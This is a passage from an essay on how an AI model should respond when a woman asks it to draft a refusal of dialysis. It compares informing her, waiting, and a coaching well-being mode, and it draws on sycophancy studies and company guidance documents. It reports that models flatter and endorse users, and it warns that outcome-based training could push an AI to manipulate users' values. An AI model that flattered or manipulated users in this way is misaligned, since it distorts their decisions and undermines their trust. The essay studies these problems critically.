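Whether this reply holds depends on how many people would later be glad of the treatment, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people refuse dialysis, 60 of them would be glad of it if they received it, and the evidence persuades 60 per cent of those 60 and 20 per cent of the other 40. Judged by what they would later think, 24 people then wrongly refuse and 8 wrongly accept, a total of 32 mistakes. Giving dialysis to everyone would lead to 40. But if 70 of the 100 would be glad of it, informing them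 leads to 34 mistakes (28 + 6) and overriding them leads to 30.

On these assumptions, overriding people makes fewer mistakes once more than two-thirds of them would be glad to have had dialysis. Few people would conclude from this that doctors may treat competent patients by force. So the case for informing can't rest only on how many decisions turn out well. It also depends on the woman's authority over her own treatment, and anyone who rejects that authority will find the case much weaker.

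The hardest objection to answer is that facts don't move people who cannot imagine them. Healthy people still predicted a negative mood when researchers told them to imagine having been on dialysis for at least a year. The woman might repeat every figure correctly and still picture the first terrible week.

One reply is that the assistant's aim is to help her decide well, which she can do without changing her mind. People also act on facts they can't picture, such as when they avoid a food after hearing that it made others ill. If figures mean little to her, she could visit a clinic or talk to patients, preferably including someone who stopped treatment. These experiences are more vivid than statistics but less representative, so they work best alongside the figures. Even so, some people will refuse treatment because of a fear that no evidence will change, and an assistant that doesn't override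 people has to accept this, even though some of them would have been glad of the treatment.

### When waiting is worth its cost

Waiting helps if the woman might change her mind in the meantime and would otherwise have done something she couldn't undo. In the simplest case, it is worthwhile if:

p × G > C

Here p is the chance that she will change her mind while she waits, G is how much she would gain in that case from having kept the choice open, and C is how much she loses by waiting. If p is 0.2, G is 10 and C is 1, waiting is worthwhile because p times G is 2, which is greater than C. If waiting means months of nausea and dread, so that C is 3, waiting is not worthwhile because C is then greater than p times G.

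The woman's own values determine G and C. If she would be glad to discover she had been wrong about dialysis, G is large. If she thinks getting used to dialysis would mean giving up something important, she may set G at zero, and then no wait is worthwhile for her.

She can also withdraw a written refusal for as long as she has capacity, so putting off the drafting gains her little. Adding a review date keeps most of the benefit of waiting and takes almost no effort. It would be particularly useful if she had just come out of hospital, since people's wishes for less treatment after a hospital stay often fade within months.

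The decision about treatment itself is different. If her kidneys are about to fail completely, she can wait without dialysis, which may kill her, or wait while receiving the dialysis she refused. An assistant that suggested "just waiting" would be recommending one of these without saying which.

Starting dialysis is easier to undo than dying, because patients can stop treatment. When a choice is irreversible, it is more reasonable to take extra care than to always favour the reversible option, because that rule would leave nobody able to refuse life-saving treatment. The assistant should check her understanding more thoroughly than it would for a request to cancel a holiday, and make sure that she has spoken to her doctors, but the decision remains hers.

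### A mode trained for long-term well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that assistants should sometimes do more than inform. Training on immediate ratings works well for summarising a document or writing code. But people also ask for help with relationships, habits and difficult choices, where the answer they want to hear may not serve them best. Anderson and colleagues therefore want providers to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being.

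In this mode, the user chooses the assistant's role. A concierge carries out the task, so the woman's assistant would draft her refusal of dialysis. A collaborator thinks the task through with her, and would help her work out what she dreads about dialysis. A coach challenges her, and might ask how refusing fits with her wish to see her granddaughter grow up. If the assistant disagrees with the user, it briefly explains why, referring to her stated goals or the evidence. She can overrule it, change her goal or switch roles.

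To train such a mode, a company needs to know how its advice turned out. The cheapest method that Anderson and colleagues suggest is to score individual replies for features that psychologists link with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. A more expensive method trains a second model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The most expensive method compares whole series of conversations by whether people ended up with less regret or greater clarity. Users who agreed would answer questions days or weeks later, and companies would check that the answers measured what they were supposed to before using them for training.

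The proposal relies partly on a trial of AI advice described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60 per cent of the time, and the stakes made no clear difference to how often they followed advice.

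People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse right afterwards than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the groups' well-being did not detectably differ. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether the advice was better than no conversation. It also relied on people's own reports of whether they had followed the advice.

These results are good evidence that people act on what an assistant tells them, but weaker evidence for a well-being mode. Luettgau and colleagues also varied GPT-4o's instructions, and a set that drew on methods from psychological therapy made no difference to people's well-being. Giving the model personal information about the user helped slightly. Training can change a model more than instructions can, but the trial is a reason not to assume that an assistant will improve people's lives just because its developers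 want it to.

Anderson and colleagues also cite research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them without good reason. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49 per cent more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When other users had judged that they were, the models still took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time.

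The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On 7-point scales, people whose behaviour was endorsed felt about one point more "in the right" and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated the replies as better and trusted the model more.

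The experiments did not include a neutral model, so they can't show how much of the difference came from endorsement and how much from disapproval. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to people saying they would be more likely to use the model again (13 per cent more likely than those who met disapproval). It does not mean they could not manage without it.

This research strongly supports the diagnosis behind the well-being mode, because an assistant that learns from immediate ratings will learn to endorse people if they rate endorsement highly. It also casts doubt on the idea that serving someone's present preference leaves it unchanged. If the woman is wavering and her assistant calls her refusal brave and clear-sighted, she may become surer of it, which would also be an induced change, in favour of the wish she already has.

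### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for her own good without her agreement. Critics of the well-being mode say it would build in contested ideas about how to live, and a coach's challenges could become coercive. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the role, see the reasons for any challenge and be free to overrule it. They concede that some paternalism would remain, because default settings, labels and wording can still steer people. They also want outsiders to be able to audit the mode.

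Someone who chooses a coach does agree to be challenged, but that agreement may not cover every subject. A woman who chose the coach in January to help her exercise more has not obviously asked it to argue with her in June about whether to die. For a decision this serious, the assistant should ask again which role she wants.

The right to overrule also has limits, because it protects her final decision but not how she reaches it. If a coach had worn her down or told her only one side, she would no longer want to overrule it. People in the trial followed advice at a high rate, so few of them would have used such a right. That doesn't show that they were influenced in this way, since they may have judged the advice to be good.

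Measuring success by regret would also leave out the woman if she refuses dialysis and dies, because she could not answer a questionnaire six months later. The answers would come from people who started dialysis and from those who survived without it. An assistant trained on them could learn to recommend dialysis partly because the people who rejected its advice and died were missing from the data. Judging conversations by how people feel at the end also gives an AI a reason to change what they care about, as the final rule did with Derek. Anderson and colleagues want explicit limits on manipulation during training, but developers would have to recognise manipulation to limit it.

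Zhi-Xuan and colleagues picture a good assistant differently. Their assistant does not claim to be certain what a user wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps the user make the most informed choice they can and stays neutral about which is best, without trying to optimise their life. It also respects the values behind the user's requests, which can matter more than the request itself, and lets those values change without manipulating or restricting them.

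On this view, the assistant can stay neutral about whether she should have dialysis and still tell her that she is probably too pessimistic about patients' moods, and that refusing may conflict with something she says she values. It should not decide that a contented year on dialysis is worth more than the death she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an AI might serve the preferences she would have if she were better informed, but they think that standard cannot settle cases where her values themselves change, because the later values are no better informed than the earlier ones.

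The two proposals are similar, since coaching is also a role and good coaches have standards, such as challenging people for reasons they can recognise as their own. They disagree mainly about what counts as success. If a company trains a coach to meet those standards, the coach succeeds when it challenges her fairly, whatever she decides, but a fair conversation that ends in refusal might count as a failure if the company trains the coach to reduce regret. The first measure is safer for a decision about life and death because applying it doesn't require knowing how her life would have gone.

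Standards for a role also leave questions open. A doctor may be expected to make a recommendation, while a solicitor drafting the same document would mainly check that the client understood it. It isn't obvious which one a general-purpose assistant should resemble. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should settle such questions collectively, but at present AI companies mostly settle them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their assistants

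*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to behave, and the company uses it in training. Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", consider the goals behind them, and respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. In the document's example, a programmer wants a fault fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong. Claude can say so, but should then try to fix it the programmer's way. This applies the pattern of informing without overriding to a much smaller matter.

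Claude should also give weight to users' long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic or dishonest. Askell and colleagues warn that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment. Their test for excessive reliance on Claude is whether the user would endorse that reliance on reflection. They suggest drawing on what people already know about being a good presence in someone's life, including that flattery and manipulation are corrosive and moralising is disrespectful. They do not define flourishing as whatever a user will later prefer, so the document does not commit Claude to serving the woman's future self.

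OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected.

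Both companies therefore want their assistants to look beyond the literal request and leave users in charge of their own lives. Anthropic wants its assistant to weigh a user's long-term flourishing alongside their autonomy, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on the user's ability to choose. The difference may be small for the woman's request, since telling her the evidence and then helping her would fit either approach.

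OpenAI's update also covers how a model should use past conversations and stored memories to understand what someone wants. If the woman said last spring that she would do anything to see her granddaughter finish school, the assistant could remind her. But it should not treat that remark as her true preference and today's request as a lapse, because she may have changed her mind. An assistant that kept steering her back to an old statement would be an example of the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe.

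General values don't settle a case like hers, because her agency is a reason to draft the refusal, while minimising harm might seem a reason to hesitate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to show a model what to do in difficult cases. Models may not follow the documents, either. OpenAI has said that its models do not yet fully reflect the update, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. Askell and colleagues likewise warn that Claude might not always live up to their document.

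### Working through the woman's request

The assistant should first ask her directly what she means. Someone who says she would rather die than live on dialysis may be refusing a treatment, or she may be thinking of killing herself. Askell and colleagues think Claude should probably follow guidelines for talking safely about suicide when the business using it might want a cautious approach. But an assistant that replied only with a crisis line number would in effect be declining to help with a decision she is entitled to make. If she is in immediate danger, the assistant should help her reach someone before it works on any document.

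Suppose she is not suicidal, understands her diagnosis and is refusing the dialysis her doctors have offered. The assistant asks what worries her most, and she says she expects to be miserable every day. This is a prediction, so the evidence about patients' moods is relevant. The assistant can tell her that patients' everyday moods are on average much better than healthy people expect, and point out any ways she differs from the patients studied. It should add that some patients do feel miserable, and that doctors can offer conservative management if she refuses dialysis.

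It should not tell her that she will change her mind. Nothing it knows supports that claim, and she might reasonably feel that it was dismissing what she had just said. It can ask whether any of this makes a difference to her and suggest questions for her kidney specialist, such as how long she would likely live with each treatment and whether she could have dialysis at home.

If she still wants the refusal, the assistant should draft it well and include her reasons in her own words, because they will help her doctors and family if she later loses capacity. "I expect to be miserable" and "I do not want to depend on a machine, however I feel" would justify different decisions in a case like Margo's. The assistant can offer to add a review date in three months. If she declines, it should not raise the subject again unless she does or something important changes, such as a new treatment becoming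 available.

The assistant's reply should depend on her reasons. If she is afraid of being a burden to her husband, statistics about mood will not help, and the assistant may help most by suggesting that she ask him. If she says that she has had a good life and wants to die at home, the assistant should check that she knows what conservative management involves and then start writing.

### If she can try dialysis first

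A trial would let her judge dialysis from experience instead of a forecast, which is the best answer to the objection that people can't imagine living on it. If her doctors think a trial is feasible, the assistant should mention it. Calling it a trial would be more honest than calling it a delay, because she would be having the treatment she wanted to avoid.

She and her doctors should agree beforehand how long the trial will last and what would count as success. Two weeks would probably be too short, because the patients who reported good moods had all been on dialysis for at least three months. She also needs to know that she can stop early. Otherwise, people around her may treat her agreement to a trial as agreement to ongoing dialysis, and a husband who has just begun to hope may make it very hard for her to stop.

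A trial can mislead in either direction. Someone who keeps asking herself whether to stop treatment may, like the colostomy patients awaiting a reversal, adapt less well than someone who has committed to it. But the trial may also change her values. If she is content after three months because she has stopped caring about the independence she once prized, her answer will rest on her later values, and the original question was whether those should decide.

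She can decide for herself whether this matters. If she says she would like to find out whether she is wrong, a trial suits her. If she says she doesn't want to become someone who puts up with dialysis, a trial would risk the change she wants to avoid, and the assistant should accept her refusal of the trial too.

### If she has already tried it

If the woman spent a year on dialysis before a transplant that has now failed, the evidence about healthy people's mistakes no longer applies to her. She knows how dialysis felt, and her experience is a better guide than other patients' average mood. The assistant should be much more willing to draft the refusal without first presenting studies.

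The assistant might still ask how long she was on dialysis and what was worst about it. Two weeks of emergency treatment in intensive care would have taught her little about ordinary life on dialysis. If exhausting journeys to the clinic were the worst part, treatment at home might solve the problem. She may also remember that time as worse than it was, as other transplant patients did. That possibility justifies asking whether she kept a diary or whether her family remembers that year differently, but not telling her that her memory is wrong.

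### If she asks to be held to her decision

The woman might foresee that her resolve will weaken, and tell the assistant that if she ever asks for dialysis, it should refuse to help and remind her of what she wrote. This resembles Alice's request for help in resisting fast food, but wrongly obstructing a request for dialysis could kill the woman, whereas wrongly keeping Alice from a burger does her very little harm.

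The request also differs from a self-binding directive in psychiatry, which usually draws on past episodes of the illness, because the woman has never been on dialysis. What she calls weakening may be her discovering that she was wrong. If she has capacity when she asks for treatment, her doctors should follow her new decision, and an assistant has no more right than they do to stand in her way.

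The assistant can still do part of what she asks. It could keep a statement of her reasons and agree to show it to her once if she changes her mind, together with anything she has since learned about dialysis. If she reads it and still wants treatment, the assistant should help her contact the clinic that day. It should tell her now that it won't do more than this, so that she doesn't count on it to. If her real fear is that others will put her on dialysis after she has lost capacity, she needs an advance directive and someone she trusts to speak for her, and the assistant can help her arrange both.
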